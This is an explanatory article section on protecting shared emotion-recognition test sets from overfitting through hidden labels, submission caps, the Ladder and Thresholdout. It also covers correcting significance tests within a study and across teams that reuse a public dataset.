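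## How can a shared test set stay reliable over many submissions?

A lock box protects a test set from one team's tuning, but on a public dataset every team already has the labels. An organiser can prevent this by giving out the recordings, keeping the test labels private, and scoring the predictions teams send in. Teams can still learn something about the hidden labels from each score, so the organiser also has to decide how many submissions to accept, how much to reveal about each one, and when to replace the test set.

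### Emotion challenges with hidden labels

The fifth Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), described in *AV+EC 2015* (Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues, 2015), let each team upload test predictions up to five times, and the organisers did not compete. Teams had to predict arousal and valence from moment to moment in recordings of 27 French speakers working in pairs over video calls. The training, validation and test sets each contained nine speakers.

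The organisers used the validation data to choose their starter system's type of network, the amount of smoothing and the weight of each signal. The system's concordance correlation fell from 0.476 on the validation data to 0.444 on the test data for arousal, and from 0.461 to 0.382 for valence. Versions that used only one kind of signal also did worse on the test data in eight of ten comparisons. Tuning on the validation data would produce such gaps, but each set had only nine people, so the emotions of the people in the test set may have been harder to predict.

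Two more recent challenges, at the Odyssey workshop in 2024 and the Interspeech conference in 2025, used MSP-Podcast. *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (2024) and *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) both say the hidden labels came from the dataset's test-3 portion. The Odyssey test had 2,347 clips from 187 speakers, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024). *MATER* (2025), an Interspeech entry, reports 3,200 clips for the Interspeech test. At least 853 of the Interspeech clips must have been new, but the rest may include clips already used to score teams in 2024.

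Hiding the test labels still leaves open how teams may use the validation data. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* confirmed with the organisers that no rule prevented training on this data. For some later submissions, it added validation clips that raters had labelled "other" or disagreed about. It estimated that adding more of the remaining clips would gain at least 1–2%, but left them out to keep its results consistent. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) also trained on parts of the validation set. Training on validation clips is legitimate, but a team can't then use the same clips to choose between versions of its model, so it has more reason to rely on its test scores.

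The hidden test set in *MATER* had equal numbers of clips for each of eight emotions, but the validation data did not. To save submissions, *MATER* drew five balanced samples of 2,608 clips from the validation data and judged its models by their average score.

A short deadline also limits how much teams can adapt to a test set. Hume AI's *Introducing the ACII 2026 Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* announced a contest using 743 hours of recorded two-person conversations. The test set was scheduled for release on 20 May 2026, with submissions due five days later.

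### Twelve teams and four splits

A challenge can also test every team's method in several ways, which individual papers rarely do. In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) asked teams to use heart activity, breathing, sweat, skin temperature and muscle activity to predict how 30 people said they felt while watching eight videos. Two videos were meant to cause fear, two boredom, two relaxation and two amusement. The viewers had continuously reported their valence and arousal by moving a joystick on a nine-by-nine grid.

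Eighteen teams applied, the organisers invited 15, and 12 finished. The recordings came from an existing dataset, so the organisers couldn't rely on keeping them secret and made teams promise not to look for the original data. Teams could run up to three trial tests on half of the test data, and eight teams did.

The organisers divided the data in four ways and compared each team with two baselines, one that guessed at random within the scale and one that always predicted the average rating in the training data.

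| Split | Training data | Test data | Teams that beat the average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Four-fifths of the people | The other fifth | 7 of 12 |
| Time | The beginning of each video | Later parts of the same videos | 7 of 12 |
| Emotion | Videos for three emotions | Videos for the fourth | 5 of 12 |
| Induction | One video per emotion | The other video for that emotion | 3 of 12 |

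All 48 results beat random guessing, but only 22 (46%) beat always predicting the average rating. Random guessing is easy to beat because a program can do so by learning where ratings usually fall, without using the recordings. For example, if someone reports a 5 on a scale from 1 to 9, a random guess is off by two points on average, while a program that always answers 5 is exactly right.

Even the 46% may be too high. In the person split, the narrowest win was by 0.008 points. This was statistically significant, but the test used many reports per second from only 30 people. The test accounted for some people and videos having larger errors overall, but not for the similarity between neighbouring moments.

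The choice of split also changed the conclusions. Team 1 predicted ratings better for new people than for later parts of the videos, while team 4 did the reverse. Someone who saw only team 1's results might conclude that the link between body and feeling is similar across people but changes over time. Coles and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from one team's model. More teams did better than guessing the average rating in the person and time splits, where the training data included the test videos, than in the other two. This would be expected if some programs had learned to recognise particular videos, as some EEG systems do.

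To check whether the programs used the bodily signals, the organisers replaced the test recordings of three promising signals with random numbers. Accuracy fell in all but one test, though the real recordings improved predictions by at most 0.33 points. Random numbers don't resemble a real heartbeat, so a program might do worse simply because its input was strange. Swapping in a real recording from another moment would be a stricter check. The organisers also looked for a separate dataset with similar measurements to test the programs on, but found none.

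### How many submissions can 1,280 trials support?

An organiser can use the formula given earlier for models fixed in advance to set a submission budget. For k models and n independent trials, there is a 95% probability that every score is within this distance of its true value:

√(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

With 1,280 trials, the margin is 4.5 points for 5 submissions and 6.2 for 500. An organiser can also use the formula to work out how many models to accept. The limit is 15 models if they can tolerate an error of 5 points, and 251 if they can tolerate 6.

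These numbers hold only if teams fix all their models before seeing any scores. A team that sees scores can build its next model from earlier ones that scored well on this test set by luck. The table compares the margins with the false gain from the majority-vote attack described earlier, all in percentage points.

| Submissions | Margin, all fixed in advance | Margin, each based on earlier scores | False gain from the attack |
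|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 12 | 2 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 38 | 6 |
| 500 | 6.2 | No useful limit | 19 |

With 500 submissions, the attack produces an error three times the margin for models fixed in advance. With five submissions, it gains only about two points, so a submission cap like AVEC's offers substantial protection.

The margin also depends on who sees the scores. If a hundred teams each submit five models and everyone sees every score, the margin is the same as for one team with 500 submissions. If each team sees only its own scores until the challenge ends, the margin is 13 points, because a team can react only to its own earlier results. All these figures assume independent trials. If the 1,280 trials are only as informative as 261 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the margins for 5 and 500 models fixed in advance rise to about 10 and 14 points.

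### The Ladder

Instead of limiting submissions, an organiser can reveal less about each one. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do this:

1. Choose a step size, such as 2 points.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden labels, but don't show the score yet.
3. If it beats the published best by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

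Here is an invented series of submissions from one team.

| Submission | Hidden score | Needed for a new record | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | Any score | 60% |
| 2 | 61.1% | Above 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.9% | Above 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 63.8% | Above 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 58.7% | Above 64% | 62% |
| 6 | 64.6% | Above 64% | 64% |

The team never learns that its fourth submission scored higher than its third, or that its fifth was much worse. This weakens the majority-vote attack, which relies on small differences between the scores of random lists. A random list can still set a record by luck, but each record makes the next one less likely, so k random lists produce only about log k records.

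The Ladder guarantees that the best published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. The error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas publishing every score allows errors of order √(k/n). This guarantee doesn't cover the other models, whose scores the Ladder never releases.

A fixed step can be hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. A new model must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If exactly one of the two models is right on 200 of the 1,280 trials, the new model must be right on at least 108 of those, a lead of 1.25 percentage points. If they differ on only 50 trials, it needs 29, a lead of 0.6 points. In a test with 4,000 labels and an attack adapted to the Ladder, the published score stayed within the range expected from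 chance. However, the automatic rule is a practical guide, and the proof covers only the fixed step.

Bertran and colleagues got a stronger guarantee by telling teams only whether they had set a record. With 1,280 independent trials, 50 submissions and at most seven records, their formula gives a margin of about 9 points, compared with 38 when teams see exact scores. Allouah and Duchi showed that the Ladder's protection weakens when there are several ways to set a record, so an emotion challenge should combine valence and arousal into one score.

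### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for a different purpose. It estimates the accuracy of every model, including those that don't set records. The organiser needs both the training data and the hidden test data:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as two disagreements.
2. Score the model on the training data and on the hidden data.
3. Add random noise to the threshold.
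4. If the difference between the two scores is below the noisy threshold, return the training score.
5. Otherwise, return the hidden score with some noise added, and take one from the budget. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In this invented example, the random numbers determine the fifth column and the small changes to the hidden scores.

| Model | Training score | Hidden score | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
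|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 64.0% | 2 |
| B | 71.0% | 63.5% | 7.5 | 3.1 | 63.1% | 1 |
| C | 66.5% | 63.2% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 66.5% | 1 |
| D | 80.0% | 62.0% | 18.0 | 4.2 | 62.7% | 0 |
| E | 65.0% | 63.0% | 2.0 | None | None | 0 |

For models A and C, the team learns only that the training score was close enough to the hidden score. The answer for C is 3.3 points above its hidden score, an error the method allows in order to reveal so little. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. With this noise, changing any single trial would hardly change the probability of each answer, so the answers reveal little about any one label.

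If the hidden set is large enough, every answer given before the budget runs out is probably within a chosen tolerance of the model's true accuracy. The number of models the method can check grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the number of disagreements it can allow grows only as roughly the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on meaningless measurements, as in the earlier feature-selection example, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier built from 500 of the measurements scored over 63% on an ordinary reused test set, but Thresholdout prevented this overfitting with a threshold of 4 points. They acknowledge that the proof requires higher settings than they used. De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, object that the proof gives no guarantee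 for a test set of that size.

Modern networks can often score close to 100% on their training data, so the gap between training and test scores would exceed the threshold for almost every submission and use up the budget. The proof in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also works if the first estimate isn't a training score, so an organiser could use a cross-validated score instead.

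### Emotion datasets are too small for the guarantees

De Stefani and Upfal calculated how much hidden data Thresholdout needs to check ten models with at most one disagreement. It needs 3.7 million examples to give answers within 5 points of the truth with 90% confidence. (They print the tolerance as 0.5, but their calculation uses 0.05.) Even a useless tolerance of 50 points requires about 37,000 examples.

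A much simpler method is to divide the test set into ten parts and use a fresh one for each model, which would give the same 5-point guarantee with far fewer examples, about 10,600. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that the proven limits for methods based on noisy answers are better than those for splitting only when there are many examples and many rounds. They call this a major obstacle to using noisy-answer methods in practice.

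The Ladder needs less data than Thresholdout, but still more than emotion researchers have. With 1,280 independent trials and 500 submissions, its formula guarantees only that the best published score is within about 32 points of the truth, even with the best step size. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 330,000 independent examples. AffectNet has about 319,000 photographs with an emotion label, so even using all of them for testing would not be enough.

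These are worst-case limits, and the Ladder performed much better under attack than its proven bound. An organiser risks little by using it on a small dataset, but would be relying on its past performance rather than a guarantee.

Rogers and colleagues propose Guess and Check, which aims to get more from less data. The analyst supplies an estimate and a margin of error, and the method checks both against hidden data. If the guess passes, the analyst learns only that it passed. If it fails, the method returns an answer computed from the hidden data and becomes stricter about later guesses. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat simple data splitting even with modest amounts of data.

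De Stefani and Upfal propose RadaBound, which gives exact scores but stops when it can no longer guarantee that their error is within a chosen limit. It assigns random plus and minus signs to the test examples and measures how well the submitted models match the signs. If any model matches them well, the collection of models is flexible enough to fit noise. In a test with 4,000 hidden synthetic examples, RadaBound stopped before the error exceeded the limit.

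None of these methods can make a small test set precise. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) points out that Thresholdout does not reduce the uncertainty from having few examples, but only prevents differences within that uncertainty from being reported.

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, argued that restricting how people analyse data is bound to fail, and that better tools should make their usual practice safe. This may be right for companies with millions of test examples. For a challenge with a few thousand clips, capping submissions at five and keeping scores private protects the test set more than reusable-holdout algorithms are proven to.

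### Replacing a test set

*New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015) suggests that Thresholdout could warn users when they are exhausting a dataset. Any submission budget can serve this purpose. When the budget runs out, the organiser replaces the test set.

A replacement test set should ideally come from the same source as the original. An organiser could collect all the recordings at once, divide them at random into several hidden sets and use one per year. Scores from different years would then be comparable, but each set would be smaller. Dividing 3,200 independent clips into four sets of 800 doubles the maximum standard error of an accuracy score from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points.

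New recordings avoid this loss but may be harder or easier than the old ones. Rerunning several earlier models on the new set, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, helps separate this change in difficulty from overfitting.

Publishing the labels of a retired test set lets outsiders check them and gives everyone more training data. But nobody can safely use that set as a test again, because future models may learn from it. Research announced by Hume AI in August 2026 found that leading open-source speech-recognition models reproduce benchmark transcripts even when the audio contradicts them. Publishing labels while a test set is still in use would do more damage.

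Hiding the labels therefore won't work for the older datasets. Many researchers already have the labels for DEAP and IEMOCAP, so an organiser would need new recordings or, as in the physiology competition, a promise from every team.

### Control, cost and privacy

Hidden labels give a test set's organisers a lot of power over a field. They decide which emotions count, how to score them and which clips to include, and outsiders can't check the labels for mistakes. AVEC's organisers reduced their conflict of interest by staying out of the competition. Publishing the labels once the test set is retired allows a proper check, though this may come years after papers have relied on the scores.

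Running a challenge also takes money and time. Coles and colleagues paid every team but couldn't closely examine all the submitted code or discuss disagreements about methods. They suggest having teams review one another's code. Many teams wanted more time, larger datasets or more computing power.

Privacy is harder to protect when teams need the test recordings to make predictions. Giving out the recordings also makes the labels less secret, since a team could hire its own raters to label the clips and use those labels to choose between models.

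Running the teams' code on the organiser's computers solves both problems, and the autism challenge described earlier tested its final submissions on private scans this way. The organiser has to pay for the computing and deal with programs that won't run. Teams also can't look at the clips their models get wrong, which makes it harder to overfit but also harder to find real faults.

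## How should significance tests be corrected, within a study and across research teams?

Hidden test sets protect accuracy scores, but many emotion studies also rely on p-values, for example to show that heart rate rises with arousal or that one classifier beats another. Corrections for multiple testing make each test harder to pass as the number of tests grows. They take only simple arithmetic within one study, but are much harder to apply across teams that share a dataset, because no team knows how many tests the others have run.

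### Several tests in one study

Suppose a team tests whether six voice measurements, such as pitch and loudness, are related to rated arousal, and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.20. Without correction, five are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Three common corrections each leave a different number significant.

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so every p-value has to be at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. This keeps the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false positive) at 5% or less, even if the tests overlap.
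- **Holm** gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on. At the first failure it stops, and all the remaining tests fail too.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. The limit for the i-th smallest p-value is i × 0.05/6. The team starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is within its limit. That one passes, and so do all the smaller ones.

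| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass | 0.0083, pass |
| 0.008 | 0.0083, pass | 0.0100, pass | 0.0167, pass |
| 0.012 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.0250, pass |
| 0.030 | 0.0083, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.0333, pass |
| 0.045 | 0.0083, fail | Fail | 0.0417, fail |
| 0.20 | 0.0083, fail | Fail | 0.0500, fail |

Four measurements are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, three under Holm and two under Bonferroni. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) points out that Holm's method finds more significant results than Bonferroni's without extra assumptions. Bonferroni's only real advantage is that it is easier to explain.

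Holm suits a study with a few planned claims, because readers may rely on each claim separately. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through many voice or bodily features, where the team plans to retest the results and can tolerate a few false leads. In the earlier example of 512 tests on DEAP, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0001 to pass under Holm. If each of the 32 people contributed one number to a test, that would require a correlation of about 0.63, compared with 0.35 for a single test. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, if 40 of the 512 p-values were below 0.0039, all 40 would pass, and about two of them might be false.

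A weakness of controlling the false discovery rate is that adding tests with obvious answers can help other results pass, even if the team doesn't intend it. Suppose the team with six voice measurements adds six such tests, such as whether shouted clips are louder than whispered ones. The p-value of 0.045 is now the eleventh smallest of twelve, so its limit rises to 0.0458 and it passes. Under Holm, the results for the original six would not change.

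The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013, *Generalized Alpha Investing*). A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, holds for any kind of dependence. For six tests, it divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 2.45, and only the smallest of the six p-values would pass.

### Comparing two classifiers on one dataset

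To show that a new classifier beats an old one, a team might run both on 15 random splits of a dataset and put the 15 differences in accuracy into a t-test. This test divides the average difference by its standard error and assumes that the differences are independent. They aren't, because the splits share much of their data. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, any two training sets have eight-ninths of their data in common.

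Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction called the corrected resampled t-test. It estimates the variance of the average difference as

(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²

where J is the number of splits, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets, and s² is the variance of the differences between splits. The ordinary test uses only 1/J. The other term comes from assuming that the results of two splits have a correlation equal to the test set's share of the data.

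Suppose a team trains on 24 of DEAP's participants and tests on 8. Over 15 splits, the new classifier is 2 points better on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The ordinary standard error is 3/√15, or 0.77 points, which gives p = 0.02. The corrected standard error is 3 × √(1/15 + 8/24), or 1.9 points, which gives p = 0.31.

If the average and spread stayed the same over 1,000 splits, the difference would be 21 standard errors from zero under the ordinary test but 1.2 under the corrected test. A team using the ordinary test could therefore make almost any difference significant by running more splits, without adding any people.

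In an earlier conference version of the paper, Nadeau and Bengio tried several tests on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset, with the error rate set at 10%. The ordinary tests found nonexistent differences more often than that, while the corrected test's error rate was usually about right or slightly low. The corrected test can err in either direction because the correlation it assumes is only a rough guess. The R Project's *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes a free package for it that also covers ordinary cross-validation. For a test that leaves out each of IEMOCAP's ten speakers in turn, the same formula makes the standard error about 45% larger.

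This corrects only for overlap between splits. If the team chose the new classifier because it did well on these recordings, the difference was already inflated before the test.

### Comparing classifiers on several datasets

Demšar avoids the problem of overlapping splits by treating each dataset as a single observation. Cross-validation then supplies one score per dataset, and the uncertainty comes from how much the results vary between datasets. (The datasets should be independent, which isn't quite true of micro-expression collections that share the same videos.)

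To compare two classifiers across datasets, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the classifiers' scores, adds up the ranks of the datasets each classifier won, and checks whether the smaller total is lower than chance would explain. With five datasets, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even if one classifier wins on all five, so at least six datasets are needed to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

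The Friedman test compares three or more classifiers by ranking them within each dataset, with 1 for the best, and testing whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, researchers use a follow-up test to look for the pairs that differ. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) also describe this as the recommended approach.

One of Demšar's examples shows why a team should decide in advance which pairs to compare. It compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The standard version had an average rank of 3.14, and three versions with tuned settings had 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test found a difference somewhere among the four. The follow-up test of all six pairs required a gap of 1.25 between average ranks. The largest gap was 1.18, so no pair passed. If a team had planned only to compare each tuned version with the standard one,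 it would have had three comparisons. The Bonferroni correction would then have accepted one improvement, and Holm's method two.

Emotion researchers often have fewer datasets than this. With four methods and three datasets, the same formula gives a required gap of 2.7, and the largest possible gap is 3, so one method would have to come first on almost every dataset and the other last. The formula is only approximate for so few datasets.

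### Does a new team start a new count?

Each of these corrections applies to a family, a set of tests that share one error rate. Researchers usually include only the tests from their own paper in the family. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that this makes little sense when many teams use the same data.

They give an example that works equally well for emotion. Suppose a researcher tests whether arousal is related to heart rate and to skin sweat response, and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. With a Bonferroni correction the threshold is 0.025, so only heart rate passes. Now suppose one researcher tests heart rate and publishes the data, and a second then uses the same data to test sweat response. Each has run one test, so each uses a threshold of 0.05, and both report a finding. The data and the p-values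 are the same, but the literature contains an extra finding.

Thompson and colleagues argue that a second test doesn't start a new family just because time has passed or somebody else ran it. Otherwise, a researcher could avoid correcting for multiple tests by waiting a while between them, or a team could do so by giving each test to a different colleague. As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating tests that different people run years apart as one family if they would be one family when run all at once.

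Thompson and colleagues simulated 100 tests in a row on unrelated variables and repeated this 1,000 times. Without correction, almost every series produced at least one false positive. They also imagine a public dataset made from a well-known brain scan of a dead salmon, in which uncorrected tests had found apparent brain activity. If each team tested one region, some teams would eventually report activity, and each report would look sound by current standards.

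### Debt, spending and investing

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg need all the p-values, or at least the number of tests, before anyone draws a conclusion. On a public dataset, the next test may come ten years later. Thompson and colleagues compare three rules for tests that arrive one at a time. (The "alpha" in their names is the statistician's word for the significance threshold.)

Thompson and colleagues propose **alpha-debt**, which sets the threshold for the i-th test at 0.05/i. Each new test gets a Bonferroni correction for all the tests so far, but earlier findings keep their more lenient thresholds, so the familywise error rate still grows slowly. For independent tests, it would be about 14% after ten tests and 23% after a hundred, compared with 40% and 99% without correction.

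**Alpha-spending** divides a fixed total significance level of 0.05 among successive tests. Thompson and colleagues give each test half of what remains. The thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, so the familywise error rate stays below 5% however many tests follow.

**Alpha-investing** also starts with a budget, but discoveries add to it. In the version here, the threshold is again half the remaining budget. A test with threshold a lowers the budget by a/(1 − a) if the result is not significant and raises it by 0.05 if it is. The rule controls a version of the false discovery rate, so it allows more false positives when there are more discoveries.

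| Rule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-debt | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.00005 |
| Alpha-investing, no discoveries | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.00005 |
| Alpha-investing, one discovery, at test 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Alpha-investing, one discovery, at test 9 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

The order of the tests can matter more than the choice of rule. The next table shows how many of the six p-values from the voice example would pass under two different orders.

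| Rule | Smallest p-value first | Largest p-value first |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-debt | 3 | 3 |
| Alpha-spending | 2 | 0 |
| Alpha-investing | 5 | 0 |

If the p-values are tested from smallest to largest, each discovery adds to alpha-investing's error budget, and by the sixth test the threshold is 0.15, three times the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. In the reverse order, the budget is nearly gone before the smallest p-values are tested.

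Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that included some real effects. All three rules detected more of these effects when they were tested early. When they were tested late, alpha-debt detected the most of the three, about as many as Bonferroni applied to all the tests together. Alpha-debt can never detect fewer than Bonferroni, because its threshold is higher until the last test, where the two are equal.

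### A test on real data

Thompson and colleagues also tried the rules on the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. They tested whether the thickness of 68 brain regions was related to each of 182 measures of behaviour, a total of 12,376 tests, and treated each behaviour as if a separate team had studied it. The three sequential rules set a threshold for each team, which then applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its own 68 tests. The table shows the number of findings, averaged over 100 orderings of the behaviours for the sequential rules. In the informed order, the behaviours with the strongest results tended to come early.

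| Method | Random order | Informed order |
|---|---|---|
| One correction for all 12,376 tests | 2 | 2 |
| Each team corrects only for its own tests | 44 | 44 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If each team had corrected only for its own tests, 30 of the 182 would have reported at least one finding, compared with two under a single correction. Thompson and colleagues think there is good reason to regard the additional findings as false positives, provided that the single correction strikes the right balance between false positives and false negatives.

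It is doubtful that the dataset contains no real effects. If no brain region were related to any behaviour, about nine of the 182 teams (5%) would report a finding by chance, but 30 teams reported one. Some of the extra findings may therefore be real, and the single correction may have missed them. Chance could still explain the excess, since related behaviours would tend to produce false positives together. When a reviewer raised a similar question, Thompson and colleagues answered that they had not assumed the dataset contained no real effects and were only comparing the methods.

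They also judged the rules by three aims, and no rule meets all of them. The aims are that people who share data don't lose findings by doing so, that anyone can use the data, and that reuse doesn't raise the false positive rate.

| Rule | Sharers lose nothing | Open access | Stable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | No | No | Yes |
| Alpha-investing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alpha-debt | Yes | Yes | No |

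Alpha-spending fails the sharing criterion because the people who collected the data must use a stricter threshold to leave some of the budget for others. Alpha-investing also starts at 0.025 under the half-the-budget rule, so its "yes" in that column seems generous. Both rules fail the open-access criterion because each careless test lowers everyone else's thresholds, which gives the data's owners a reason to restrict access.

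### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

A count of tests would be of little use if it missed most of them, and recent work on a US health survey suggests how many there can be. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, which free software can download into an analysis program. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could correlate all the variables with one another and write up any significant results without having a hypothesis.

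Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers published since 2014 that linked a single NHANES variable to a single health condition. There were about four a year until 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. They suspect that AI tools helped people, including businesses that sell papers to researchers, produce these so quickly. Their main evidence is the timing, because they did not check how any particular paper had been written.

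Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a different link or a new analysis of an old one. None corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to all 28 p-values, only 13 links remained significant.

This result depends heavily on the correction method. Bonferroni would keep 12 of the 28, but Benjamini-Hochberg would keep all of them, because the list contains only published, significant results and even the largest p-value (0.044) is below 0.05. A correction must also count the nonsignificant tests, but Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine the true number of hypotheses. If it was much higher than 28, more of the 13 could fail.

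Suchak and colleagues also found signs that researchers had picked which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on a blood marker of inflammation, ten left out some of the available data. Two of them linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. There may be good reasons for such choices, but Suchak and colleagues object that the papers didn't give any. Each possible range of years adds a forking path, meaning another analysis the researchers could have chosen.

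Anyone who has the files of an emotion dataset could search them in the same way.

Suchak and colleagues want data providers to issue application numbers, as the UK Biobank does, and to require every paper to print its number. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, also argue for safeguards on freely available data. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, report that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. One journal has published its own rules, *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. An application number shows who has the data and what they planned to study, but not how many tests they ran.

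### What a register would have to record

The sequential rules require different records of earlier tests. Alpha-debt requires only the number of tests, and alpha-spending requires the threshold each one used. Alpha-investing requires the date and outcome of every test, including those that found nothing. If teams report only their successes, the alpha-investing budget keeps growing and the thresholds become more lenient, which could produce more false positives than before.

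It isn't clear whether any emotion dataset keeps such a record. The owners of CASME II could use its licence agreement to find out who has the clips, but not what those people have tested. For DEAP, the nearest thing to a count of tests is the 385 papers that Khan and colleagues found. If each had run a single test, alpha-debt would set the next threshold at 0.05/386, or 0.00013. But most of these papers train classifiers instead of testing for effects, and those that test may run hundreds of tests each.

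Readers can apply alpha-debt without a register of earlier tests by dividing 0.05 by a result's p-value. This gives the maximum number of tests, including the current one, at which the result would still be significant. A finding with p = 0.0001 would still be significant after 499 earlier tests on the same question, while one with p = 0.03 would not be significant after even one.

### A database that charges for tests

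Aharoni and Rosset describe a stricter arrangement called a quality-preserving database. Researchers tell a manager which test they want, how large an effect they hope to detect and what chance they want of detecting it. The manager sets the threshold and runs the test without giving them the data. In return, the researchers supply new data or enough money to collect it.

In their example, researcher A wants a 90% chance of detecting a certain effect at a threshold of 0.05, which takes 857 samples, exactly the number in the database. But researcher B has used up 0.001 of the error budget, so A's threshold falls to 0.049 and A now needs 863 samples. B therefore pays for six more samples, which keeps A's chance of detecting the effect at 90% while the familywise error rate stays under control.

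The scheme can continue indefinitely because, for many common tests, the significance threshold a database can support shrinks exponentially as samples are added. A modest amount of new data therefore makes up for a much stricter threshold, and the amount of new data required for a given test never exceeds a fixed limit.

Aharoni and Rosset then reduced the number of new samples each test required by adding rewards for discoveries, as in alpha-investing. They simulated 100 tests, about one in ten of which had a real effect to find, on a database that started with 2,000 samples. Every version found an average of 9.7 real effects. In the most generous version, tests usually required no new samples after the first discovery. The average number of false positives rose from 0.03 to 0.12, which is still about one in every eight or nine runs of 100 tests.

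DEAP would be too small to join such a scheme. Even with no correction, a one-sided test needs about 36 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an average change of half a standard deviation, and DEAP has 32. Adding samples would require recording new volunteers in a laboratory. Aharoni and Rosset also admit that keeping researchers away from the data makes it harder for them to explore it or clean up faulty recordings.

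Their rewards control the average number of false positives divided by the sum of the average number of discoveries and a constant, which is not quite the usual false discovery rate. The guarantee also requires each test to keep its error rate whatever the earlier tests found, and tests on the same 32 people could easily break that condition. Statisticians have continued to develop these methods, which are called "online" because the tests arrive in a stream. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) extends the approach to account for what tests cost. It also cites work on tests that overlap in time, as they normally do on a public dataset because teams work in parallel. All of these methods require someone to record the tests.

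### Objections to correcting across teams

The main dispute is over what counts as a family, the set of tests that are corrected together. Even within one study, some statisticians treat the separate effects of two factors and their combined effect as different questions, while others put them in one family. On a public dataset, the family could be anything from a single paper's tests to every test anyone has ever tried. Some researchers call an analysis confirmatory only if its authors preregistered it before seeing the data, which would make nearly all reuse exploratory and put it in one enormous family.

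Thompson and colleagues leave the definition of a family of tests open, and accept that a team may start again at 0.05 if it can explain why its question differs from earlier ones. On DEAP, a study of breathing and dominance could reasonably claim to be separate from a study of EEG and valence. But a team that has already seen its p-value has a reason to define the family narrowly, so the explanation is most credible when the team writes it down beforehand.

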